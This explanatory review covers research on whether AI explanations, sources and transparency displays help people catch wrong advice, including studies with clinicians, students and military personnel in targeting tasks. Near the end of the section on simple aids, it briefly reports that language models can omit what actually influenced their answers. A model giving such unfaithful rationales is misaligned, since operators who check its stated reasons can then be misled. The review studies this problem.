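Results vary a good deal between single experiments. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI). People given AI advice with explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people given AI advice without explanations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.09 means that the average person with explanations would outscore about 54 per cent of the people given only the advice, compared with 50 per cent if explanations made no difference.

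Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, using criteria such as how the researchers assigned people to groups and whether they excluded participants afterwards. Explanations added 0.28 standard deviations in the four studies with a high risk of bias but 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without the four high-risk studies, the overall gain falls to 0.07 and its confidence interval includes zero.

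The type of explanation made no clear difference. Feature-attribution methods, such as SHAP, added 0.11 standard deviations, examples added 0.07, and counterfactuals subtracted 0.02. Only the feature-attribution effect differed significantly from zero, but the three effects did not differ significantly from one another, so they give little reason to prefer one method.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) estimated from 999 observations that explanations gave a gain of 0.07 over AI advice alone, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. Haag's later comparison, with 7,706 participants, produced a nearly identical but far more precise estimate. Schemmer and colleagues also calculated that the true effect in a new experiment would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74. Explanations could therefore help a lot in one task and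 do real harm in another, even though the average effect is near zero.

Haag measured only the share of correct decisions, which can rise just because people accept more advice from a system that is mostly right. This is the bigger limitation for an operator who has to catch errors. Haag also could not group the studies by the AI's accuracy, because too few reported it or it varied too little. The pooled result therefore gives little reason to expect that explanations would help an analyst reject a wrong target label.

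### More trust is not better trust

Another meta-analysis, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. Atf and Lewis call this moderate in their abstract, but it is weak by the scale they use in the paper. Squaring the correlation shows that explainability accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust.

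Even a stronger correlation between explanations and trust would not show whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. Suppose an aid is right half the time. An ideal explanation would raise people's trust in the right advice and lower it by as much in the wrong advice, so a study that compared average trust with and without explanations would find no effect. An explanation that merely made all the advice more convincing would raise average trust and look like a success. If the aid is right nine times in ten, the ideal explanation would raise average trust too, so a positive correlation can't distinguish explanations that help people judge the advice from those that are just persuasive. Most of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, which would miss this difference.

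Explanations may do harm partly by increasing trust. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people judge whether cars were worth more than $15,000, with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. About half also saw SHAP explanations, and these people felt they understood the AI better. People who felt this way were, other things equal, less likely to switch from a right answer to wrong advice. But they also considered the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more switching to wrong advice.

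The two effects work in opposite directions, which could help explain why the average effect in so many experiments is close to zero. This causal account is less certain than it sounds, because the researchers could randomly assign who saw an explanation but not how much people felt they understood or how much they trusted the AI. People who trusted the AI more may have differed in other ways that made them follow it.

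### Doctors and sonographers

Most of these participants were online workers with little at stake. In the income experiment, a wrong answer cost two cents. Clinicians are more like military operators because they have professional training and are accountable for their decisions.

*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 participants. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. This tally counts small and large studies equally, so it is a rougher guide than a meta-analysis, but it shows that professional training doesn't make the results consistent.

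In two of the five studies where explanations improved clinicians' overall performance, they also made clinicians perform worse when the AI was wrong. This is the pattern in the invented example of 100 recommendations, where accuracy rises even though people accept more of the wrong advice. A third study found the same harm when the AI was wrong, but no overall effect.

Some of the medical results are more encouraging. In two studies, explanations that accompanied wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust in the AI or their understanding of it, which could make them less likely to accept the advice. In two others, experts were less likely than non-experts to follow wrong advice. In one study, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain, perhaps because the experts knew enough to judge what the explanation pointed to.

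An average can also hide large differences between people. Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a foetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days on their own and 15.7 days with the model's estimate. Adding explanations, which compared parts of the scan with parts of earlier scans, reduced the error to 14.3 days, but this further reduction was not statistically significant. The model alone was off by 9.4 days.

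Some clinicians did better with the explanations and others did worse. One agreed with the model on 49 per cent of images before seeing explanations and on 98 per cent afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97 to 69 per cent. The clinicians who later called the explanations helpful were generally the ones who had improved. But nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age, experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would improve.

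If military operators vary in the same way, a commander could not use such traits to choose the people who would benefit from explanations. A trial run might identify those people. But the study had only ten participants, so it could have missed a trait that matters. Everyone also saw the explanations in the last of three rounds, so practice may account for part of the change.

### Sources and contradictions

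People seem to do better when they can consult something besides the explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions and a language model's answer to each. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of supporting detail, links to three sources, both, or neither.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
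|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The rejection rates are low throughout because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations alone raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, as in the earlier experiments. Sources alone led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, which is the clearest sign of better calibration in any of these studies. But people who got both explanations and sources rejected hardly any more wrong answers than people who got neither.

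The best display depends on how often the model is right. If people kept the same habits, sources alone would produce more correct decisions than sources with an explanation when the model was right less than about 57 per cent of the time. Above that accuracy, adding the explanation would produce more correct decisions overall, but people would still reject fewer of the wrong answers.

It is less clear how the sources helped. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source reached the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for people who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened sources may already have been more careful. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, whereas links to fabricated or irrelevant pages could make a wrong answer look better supported.

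Explanations helped people reject wrong answers only when the explanations contradicted themselves. For example, the model wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, so anyone who compared the numbers could see the mistake. People rejected 30.3 per cent of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 16.7 per cent of those with consistent ones. However, only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not added the contradictions deliberately, so those three questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

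### When the evidence is on the screen

Few people follow a link, but many will open a document right in front of them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess claims, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Participants saw an AI's true-or-false verdict, the AI's certainty, and two boxes they could click to read the evidence. Two thirds also got a written explanation of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty. Participants then chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

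All but three participants opened at least some of the evidence, and 64 per cent opened both documents for every claim. People used 73 per cent of the right verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones. Explanations made no significant difference to either figure. This is mildly encouraging, because explanations in the earlier experiments had often made people accept more wrong advice. Warren and colleagues suggest that having the evidence at hand let people judge the advice more critically.

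The experiment can't confirm this, because it had no comparison group without the evidence. It also doesn't show that people were far better at catching errors than in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Doing more research is an easier choice than committing to the opposite answer, and people may choose it without noticing anything wrong. But it is closer to the choice facing an analyst who can ask for another drone pass.

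People read less of the evidence when they had a written explanation. Without one, 83 per cent of participants opened all the evidence, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups that had one. In this experiment, explanations seem to have saved effort without visibly worsening decisions. If the explanation had left out the one document that contradicted the verdict, participants who didn't open all the evidence might have missed it and made worse decisions.

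### Does it matter whether people can check the answer?

These findings suggest that an explanation may help people reject wrong advice when it lets them verify the answer without relying on the system. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's ability to verify a claim for themselves predicted their reliance better than explanations did. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations helped when they made checking easier.

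If so, a rationale that mentions a raised launch tube should help the drone analyst more than bars for shape and heat, because the analyst can look for the tube in the picture.

Much of the evidence fits this account. Zhang and colleagues found that people shown bars of this kind were no better at deciding when to trust the model. None of the three types of explanation that Haag compared did clearly better than the others, which is not surprising because all three mainly describe the model's behaviour. Sources and contradictions, which people can use to test the answer, were associated with more rejection of wrong answers.

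The used-car experiment is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. The language model had to base its reasons on the car's visible condition or its specifications, and participants could check these in the photographs and listing details. Each listing stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds, yet the reasons did not lead participants to reject more of the wrong advice. The facts cited were probably true but did not show whether the advice was right. Checking a fact exposes an error only if the check gives a different result when the advice is wrong. A car can have the low mileage that the model mentions and still be overpriced, and an analyst might confirm that a truck carries a long raised tube without realizing that the truck is a drilling rig.

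When people had sources, adding an explanation lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 31.8 to 23.1 per cent. The hypothesis that explanations help whenever people can verify the answer therefore also needs to change. It seems that most of the benefit comes from access to evidence, and that a fluent explanation can give people a reason to stop looking. However, the explanations and the sources came from two different AI products, so the explanations did not tell people which source to open or what to look for in it. An explanation that pointed to the decisive line in a report might do better.

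A direct test would give all participants the same advice, some of it wrong, and separately vary whether the explanation names a decisive fact and whether participants have the evidence for that fact. If the hypothesis is right, participants should reject more wrong advice only when the explanation names the fact and they have the evidence for it.

Checking also takes time. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who opened a source spent 2.1 minutes on the question, about twice as long as people who had sources and ignored them. An analyst with hundreds of labels to review could not spend that long on each, so the evidence would have to be much quicker to consult, or the analyst would have to check only the recommendations where a mistake would do the most harm. Time pressure can also make people rely more on the AI. In one of the medical studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed,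 a time limit made clinicians worse at diagnosis, and those who had AI advice made up the loss by relying on it, which works well as long as the advice is right.

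## Does it help when the aid shows its own calculations?

Some decision aids use a calculation simple enough to show on the screen. Researchers call this a transparency display. An operator who can see which factors the aid considered, and what number it gave each one, can check them against the map for mistakes. Experiments with these displays are a favourable test of the idea that explanations work when people can check the answer.

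In the most studied task, these displays led people to accept more of an aid's correct advice but not to reject more of its wrong advice. In one US Army experiment, however, a one-line reason helped people catch far more errors.

### Three levels of transparency

Many designers of these displays follow the Situation-Awareness Agent-Based Transparency model, or SAT, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It builds on Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is going on, comprehends what it means and projects what will happen next. SAT lists what an aid should show to support each of these:

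- **Level 1:** the aid's goal and what it proposes to do.
- **Level 2:** the reasoning behind the proposal.
- **Level 3:** what the aid predicts will happen if the operator agrees, and how uncertain that is.

Suppose an aid recommends an aircraft to strike the suspected missile launcher. At level 1, the operator would see that the aid's goal is the fastest strike and that it proposes a particular jet. Level 2 would add that this jet is the nearest one with enough fuel. Level 3 would add that the jet should arrive in 12 minutes, or later if a storm moves in.

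SAT helps designers choose what to display, but it doesn't establish whether the display improves decisions. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments, about half on military tasks. The overall trend favoured transparency, but the results varied with the task and the design of the display. Researchers have also interpreted the SAT levels differently, so two displays at the same level may show different things.

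### Choosing between two vehicles

Much of the evidence comes from a task that psychologists at the University of Western Australia have used in a series of experiments. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions. In each mission, a map showed an area to search and two uncrewed vehicles that could search it. The participant chose the better vehicle based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot it. The weights of these measures varied between missions, and conditions along a vehicle's path, such as rain, could change its scores. An aid called the Recommender proposed one vehicle, and the participant had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other. The aid was right 75 per cent of the time.

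Suppose travel time carries 80 per cent of the weight in a choice between a ground vehicle and a drone. The ground vehicle would take 20 minutes and the drone 24, but a symbol on the map shows rain on the ground vehicle's path that will add 8 minutes, so the drone is the better choice. If the aid leaves the rain out of its calculation, it will recommend the ground vehicle.

With the low-transparency display, the participant would see this recommendation and a table with taller rows for the measures that carry more weight. The participant could spot the mistake using the map, but would have to do the sum. The high-transparency display adds the aid's own scores as bars. Above each bar are symbols for the conditions the aid took into account, with the numbers it added or subtracted. The ground vehicle's bar would show 20 with no rain symbol above it, so a participant who compared the bar with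 the map could see that the aid had left out the rain. If the aid had counted the rain but added only 2 minutes, the symbol would appear with the wrong number.

In a tenth of the missions where the aid's advice was right, the aid made a mistake too small to change its recommendation. Participants who rejected the advice whenever they noticed a mistake would therefore sometimes have rejected correct advice.

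### More hits, but no more errors caught

Each participant used both displays, for 100 missions each.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 86% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time per correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Trust (scale of 1 to 5) | 2.41 | 2.60 |

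With the detailed display, the average participant accepted about four more of the 75 right recommendations and no more of the 25 wrong ones, which is an improvement in calibration. But participants still accepted about 7 of the wrong ones, even though the evidence of the aid's mistake was now on the screen.

Tatasciore and colleagues also report a stronger bias towards agreeing with the aid, and warn that transparency may lead people to rely too much on incorrect advice. Their result doesn't show this, because their measure of bias, c, also becomes more negative when people accept more correct advice but no more incorrect advice.

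In 20 practice missions without the aid, participants chose the right vehicle about 83 per cent of the time. With the aid, their hit and correct rejection rates imply that about 82 or 83 per cent of their decisions were correct with the low-transparency display, and about 86 or 87 per cent with the detailed display. The comparison is rough because the practice missions were few and came first, but it suggests that the aid was of little use to participants until they could see its calculations.

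The students' ability to do the task alone probably also explains why they rejected so much wrong advice. In the used-car experiment, people rejected only about 40 per cent of the wrong advice. The students had practised working out the answer, and after every mission they learned whether the aid had been right.

Trust rose with the detailed display but stayed below the middle of the scale. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023) reports another experiment, in which an explanation raised trust in an aid from 5.03 to 5.49 on a 7-point scale but had no effect on how often people followed its wrong advice.

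### Labels for doubtful advice

About half the students also saw a label with each recommendation showing whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Unlike a single reliability figure for the whole system, the label could change from one mission to the next. The labels were accurate. The aid was right 90 per cent of the time when highly confident and 60 per cent when somewhat confident, as the researchers had told participants.

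Students who saw the labels did no better overall than those who didn't, although they did pay attention to them. When the label was "highly confident", they accepted 91 per cent of the right advice and rejected 64 per cent of the wrong advice. When it was "somewhat confident", they accepted 87 per cent of the right advice and rejected 74 per cent of the wrong advice. Sensitivity was nearly the same for both, so the label changed how readily students agreed but not how well they told right advice from wrong.

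Students who saw no labels rejected 73 per cent of wrong advice. The doubtful label therefore seems to have added almost nothing, while the confident one may have made students less careful about the wrong advice it accompanied, which an operator would find the hardest to anticipate.

Advice that is right 60 per cent of the time is better than a coin toss, so someone with no other information should accept it. The doubtful label could therefore help only by prompting people to check the advice. The researchers had hoped that people who saw the label would consult the detailed display, but they found no sign of this. The label had much the same effect on acceptance and rejection with either display.

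Confidence information seemed more useful in an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in which pilots dealt with ice forming on their aircraft. But Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the aid in that experiment was right only 25 per cent of the time when its confidence was low. Pilots could do well by rejecting all low-confidence advice, and some reported doing so.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) also found no benefit from confidence estimates when people steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions. In another experiment, the researchers told 72 students beforehand which factors the aid considered, including the navigation rule that favours turning right to pass behind the other ship. These students followed the aid more than participants in an earlier study had, and performed better. However, the researchers had also changed the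 aid to take this rule into account, so the students may have found its advice more acceptable because it agreed more often with what they had been taught.

### Do people check the calculations?

A missing rain symbol only helps someone who looks for it, and several experiments suggest that people often don't look very hard.

In one version of the vehicle task, participants could verify the advice with a calculator for a small financial penalty. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) found that people with a more transparent display verified the advice less and were no more accurate in their decisions. The researchers count the reduced checking as a benefit. That is reasonable if the display did the calculator's job at a lower cost, but it is little help to a commander who wants operators to catch more errors.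 Participants did verify more often and reject more of the wrong advice when a mistake cost them more money.

People may not want the extra detail. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let 161 students across two experiments choose a display for each mission. The students chose the detailed one only about 41 per cent of the time, although there was no penalty for choosing it, and about a fifth never chose it. They chose it more often for missions they expected to be difficult, which seems sensible, but an aid can also make mistakes on missions that look easy. In the experiment that varied the stakes, students were not significantly more likely to ask for detail when more money was at risk. Having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate than always having either display.

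An aid's good record may also make people check it less. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people an aid that was reliable in either 65 or 90 per cent of missions. They told participants only that the aid was "reasonably" or "highly" reliable. Some saw just the aid's final scores for each vehicle, while others also saw how it had calculated them.

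When people saw only the final scores, those with the weaker aid used less of its correct advice than those with the stronger aid. Showing the calculations removed this difference. But among people who saw the calculations, those with the stronger aid rejected 65 per cent of its wrong advice, compared with 76 per cent for the weaker aid. An army would naturally choose the stronger aid, which would make fewer errors, but operators might miss a larger share of them. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people with the stronger aid examined the display less closely, but say they would need eye-tracking or a similar method to rule out the possibility that people looked at it and didn't understand it.

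The recommendation itself may discourage scrutiny. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), 142 students did the vehicle task both with and without recommendations. Without recommendations, students were better at judging whether the displayed information was accurate. But they were slower and chose the wrong vehicle more often, so removing the recommendation did not help overall.

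Neither of the 2025 experiments on choosing the display found that the detailed version significantly improved sensitivity overall. The researchers then pooled six of their group's experiments, including one on time pressure. On average, the detailed display led people to accept more correct advice, decide faster and trust the aid more, but it did not lead them to reject more wrong advice.

This average is probably more favorable than the full record. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) in which greater transparency made people reject less of the wrong advice and lowered their sensitivity. That experiment was evidently not in the pool, since all four of the earlier experiments there found higher sensitivity. In this kind of task, there is good evidence that transparency helps people use right advice, but it seems to have either no effect or a harmful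 one on how well they catch errors.

### A one-line reason for changing route

The US Army Research Laboratory study *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found a much larger effect on catching errors. Participants guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching camera feeds for threats. When the convoy approached a possible danger, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested another route. It made 18 suggestions over three missions, 6 of which were wrong.

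One group of 20 people received only the suggestion. A second group also received a short reason, such as a potential roadside bomb on the current route. A third group received the reason and the age of the report behind it, for instance one hour. In a second experiment with 60 new participants, the map showed possible dangers on both the current and alternative routes, and the reasons covered both.

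| Average per person | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Map shows dangers on current route only** | | | |
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| **Map shows dangers on both routes** | | | |
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |

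In the first experiment, the short reason raised the correct rejection rate from 46 to 81 per cent and hardly changed the hit rate, which is the effect an explanation should have if it calibrates trust.

RoboLeader's reasons probably helped because participants could check them against messages from their commander, who sometimes reported whether a danger on the route was real or had passed. All the groups got these messages, but a person who knew that RoboLeader was avoiding a bomb also knew which message mattered. This result fits well with the previous section's suggestion that explanations may help when they name a decisive fact and people have the evidence for it.

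Adding the age of the report undid most of the improvement. The researchers think the age created ambiguity, which encouraged people to defer to the agent. A four-hour-old report may be out of date or still correct, and its age alone isn't enough to tell which.

Trust averaged 54.4 on a scale from 12 to 84 in the group that caught the most errors, and 61.6 in the group that also saw the age of the report. A developer who chose the display with the highest trust score would have picked one with which operators missed more than twice as many wrong suggestions.

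In the second experiment, the reasons made no significant difference. They had less room to help, because people without reasons already accepted only one wrong suggestion in six. But all three groups also rejected more than a quarter of the right suggestions, compared with less than a tenth in the first experiment. With more dangers on the map, people seem to have been more willing to overrule the agent, whether it was right or wrong. They made slightly fewer correct decisions overall than people in the first experiment, but this comparison is loose because the two experiments used different participants and different amounts of information.

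### From simple aids to neural networks

Most of the participants in these experiments were students. The convoy participants came from a university recruitment pool and were about 21 years old on average. Tatasciore and colleagues note that experiments with experts in more realistic simulations have generally also found that transparency improves performance. Trained operators might benefit more from the detailed display than novices do, because in the second of the 2025 experiments on choosing the display, it improved sensitivity in the last block of missions but not in the first. But operators in the field also have more information to deal with and more to do at once.

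The results are harder to generalize to other types of aid than to other types of participant. The bars in the vehicle task show the numbers the aid used, so the explanation is faithful by design. Participants had only three measures and a few conditions to compare, could see the correct values on the same screen, and knew which two kinds of mistake to look for. A heat map from a neural network has none of these advantages.

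The results apply more directly to some parts of a military system than to others. Choosing among the aircraft that the Maven Smart System ranks, for example, is much like the students' task. Showing users the ranking algorithm's calculations might therefore help them accept good choices of aircraft, but it would not help them check the label on the target.

The comparison gives little reason to expect heat maps to help operators reject wrong labels, since even a faithful and checkable display did not increase correct rejections in the vehicle task. The comparison doesn't rule out a benefit, because the students could already find everything they needed on the map. An explanation might help more if it drew attention to something the operator would otherwise miss, as the short reason apparently did in the convoy experiment.

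A language model's written rationale can look just like RoboLeader's reason, and an operator could check it against other reports in the same way. But the researchers scripted RoboLeader's suggestions and reasons together, so the two always matched. The experiments with planted hints showed that a language model can leave out what influenced its answer, so an operator might confirm the stated reason without examining the real one.

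## What happened when explanations were tested on military personnel?

In two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap closed when participants saw more detailed information. This is good evidence that extra information can reduce soldiers' reluctance to use AI, but it doesn't show that the information helps them reject wrong advice. Three other studies of military personnel don't answer that question either, because one tested labels without explanations, one compared types of explanation with each other, and one asked officers what kind of AI they would trust.

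### Strikes proposed by officers and by AI

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting. They planned the project as an experimental survey in which participants would assess intelligence from either an AI system or human analysts about a target in a simulated scenario, according to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

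Shereshevsky (2026), one of the three researchers, summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. According to the essay, the preference for human officers was especially clear when a strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning incidental harm to civilians and their property. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky does not say how large the gap between officers and AI was.

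The researchers call this gap algorithmic aversion, but the term fits only if the intelligence from the AI was at least as good as the intelligence from the officers. A participant who believed that real targeting software makes more mistakes than real officers had a sensible reason to approve fewer of the AI's strikes.

Such a belief could also explain why the gap was widest when many civilians were at risk. Suppose a commander thinks that officers identify targets correctly 90 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent. The commander might want to be 70 per cent sure before approving a strike that endangers few civilians, and would accept an identification from either source. If the strike endangered many civilians, the commander might want to be 85 per cent sure, and would accept only the officers' identification. The small difference in believed accuracy would then affect the decision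 only when many civilians were at risk, even if the commander had no special fear of machines.

### What the extra detail contained

In the paper's abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers write that "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations. A reader who commented on Schneier's post, citing page numbers, describes these features as three points of source data for each strike scenario, which may not have shown participants how the model worked.

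If that description is right, participants saw evidence about the target, not an explanation of the model. The result would then be similar to that of the civilian experiment in which links to sources helped people judge a language model's answers. It would provide little evidence on whether SHAP bars or heat maps reduce aversion.

The same reader's notes suggest that only the second experiment included the source data. If so, more and less detail were tested in separate experiments, and other differences between those experiments could have contributed to the change.

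The gap in approval between strikes from officers and strikes from the AI could also close in more than one way. Suppose participants approved 60 per cent of the officers' strikes and 50 per cent of the AI's. Extra detail might raise the AI's figure to 60, or it might make participants more critical of the officers and lower the officers' figure to 50. A developer who wanted operators to use an AI system more would welcome only the first result.

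### Why more approval is not better calibration

Even if the detail did make participants approve more of the AI's strikes, its effect on calibration would depend on whether the additional strikes were sound. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 strikes, of which 60 are sound and 40 rest on a mistaken identification. Without detail, commanders approve 50, of which 36 are sound and 14 mistaken. With detail, they approve 60, but that total alone doesn't show how many are sound.

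If all ten additional strikes are sound, the hit rate rises from 60 to 77 per cent and the correct rejection rate stays at 65 per cent, so calibration improves. If all ten are mistaken, the hit rate stays at 60 per cent and the correct rejection rate falls to 40 per cent. Approvals rise equally in both cases, so researchers who recorded only approvals would count both as a reduction in aversion.

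Shereshevsky reports results on approvals but does not separate the right approvals from the wrong ones. Separating them would be harder than in the experiments with income predictions or search vehicles. Researchers can decide in advance that the supposed missile launcher is really a school bus, but whether a strike on a real launcher justifies the expected harm to civilians is partly a matter of judgement.

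For the same reason, a preference for human officers doesn't rule out automation bias. If participants approved 80 per cent of mistaken strikes proposed by an officer and 70 per cent of those proposed by an AI, they would seem averse to AI by comparison but would still be approving most of its mistaken strikes. The experiments are evidence against the simpler claim that military personnel defer to a recommendation just because a machine produced it.

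Shereshevsky mainly disputes that claim. He argues that legal and ethical scholars have repeated the assumption of automation bias so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom, although there is little evidence for it in targeting. He also calls the work "a single study with clear limitations" and wants further research on the conditions under which people rely on AI more or less.

Time is likely one of those conditions. The University of Haifa's description of the project mentions no time limit, and no real strike depended on the answers. People may behave differently when they review targets all day under orders. This might help explain the contrast with press reports from Gaza such as *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), which described little human oversight of the Lavender system.

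Approval also depends on factors other than trust in the source. According to the reader's notes on the paper, men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. A vengeful participant might approve a strike despite doubting the intelligence behind it.

Shereshevsky considers the number of targets a more serious risk than blind trust, though he bases this on theory rather than the experiments. His example is a human team that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. If commanders approved all of the team's targets but only half of the AI's, they would still approve about 90 times as many AI targets in a year. A commander who reviewed 50 targets alone in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes to review each one and any source data.

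### Shoot or hold fire

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues describe a simulation run by an Australian team. It came closer than a survey can to showing what people would do with a weapon sight in front of them. In 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team from 500 metres away. They watched clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared near a member of the team. They could click the mouse to shoot or let the clip finish.

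The trainees' orders allowed them to shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent. In one series of clips, the stranger produced either a rifle or a camera, and in the other, a gun or a phone. The correct decision was to shoot if the stranger had a weapon and hold fire otherwise. Some clips carried text labels, which could be correct or wrong, imitating those of Athena AI, a commercial system that recognises objects in video.

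The researchers first showed clear video to 54 trainees. When the labels made no difference, they suspected that the scenes were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 trainees.

| Label on the screen | Correct decisions, clear video | Correct decisions, blurred video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |

The researchers attribute these figures to the rifle-and-camera series, but the figures average out to the overall accuracy for both series, so they probably cover all the clips. The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. In the blurred round, trainees did slightly better with wrong labels than with correct ones, but the difference was about three decisions out of 108. With so few trainees, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

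Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the trainees ignored the labels because they trusted their own eyes. The trainees often misjudged what they saw. The camera had an unusual shape, and many apparently mistook it for a weapon. When a stranger in military clothing carried the camera and the label was wrong, the researchers' statistical model put the chance of correctly holding fire at 32 per cent in clear video and 20 per cent in blurred video. When the stranger carried the rifle instead, the chance of correctly shooting was 94 per cent in clear video and 87 per cent in blurred video.

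This makes it hard to accept another of the researchers' conclusions, that the trainees hesitated to shoot. They base it on accuracy in the clear round, which was 96.1 per cent for holding fire and 68.9 per cent for shooting. These figures fit the model only if they are shares of the trainees' own decisions, which would mean that trainees who held fire were nearly always right, while almost a third of the shots hit someone unarmed.

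The trainees could therefore have used some help, but these labels offered little. Half were wrong by design, so a label was about as informative as a coin toss. The researchers had also warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and many trainees reported that they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. Their distrust was well calibrated, because labels this unreliable should be ignored. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that future experiments use an AI that is right about 80 per cent of the time, which would show whether trainees also ignore labels that are usually correct.

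The trainees' accounts of how the labels affected them did not match their performance. In clear video, they reported that correct labels had no effect in 51.8 per cent of responses. In blurred video, fewer trainees reported no effect. They said that correct labels had helped in 37.7 per cent of cases and that wrong labels had hurt in 45.2 per cent, yet their accuracy hardly varied with the label. They also remained confident when they were wrong, and were more confident overall in the blurred round than in the clear round.

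The task recorded behaviour, but it was far from combat. Some trainees found the clips slow and felt no urgency, and only four of the 81 had combat experience. The labels also came without explanations. An enlarged picture of the camera's lens might have given a trainee a reason to look again, which the word "camera" alone does not, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Comparing types of explanation

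Pokorny tested explanations on military professionals in a 2026 study of logistics. The AI model predicted supply risks and was right 83.3 per cent of the time. The 135 participants came from France, India, Japan and the United States. Each saw the model's output with either SHAP values, counterfactuals or confidence intervals (which show how uncertain a prediction is), and worked in one of three simulated settings, which Pokorny calls permissive, degraded and contested.

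The setting affected trust calibration much more than the type of explanation did, accounting for about 52 per cent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. The type of explanation had its largest effect on people's satisfaction, accounting for 30 per cent by the same measure. A headquarters that chose a display by asking users which one they liked could therefore choose one that did little to improve their judgement.

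The best type of explanation for calibration also depended on the setting. SHAP did best in contested settings and counterfactuals in permissive ones. Pokorny concludes that military software should adapt its explanations to the situation and to the user's culture. A sample of 135 people is small for such a broad conclusion. Three types of explanation and three settings make nine groups of about 15 people each, or about four from each country. The evidence for cultural differences was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

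A comparison between three types of explanation can't show whether any of them is better than no explanation. In a contested setting, SHAP might help, or it might just do less harm than counterfactuals.

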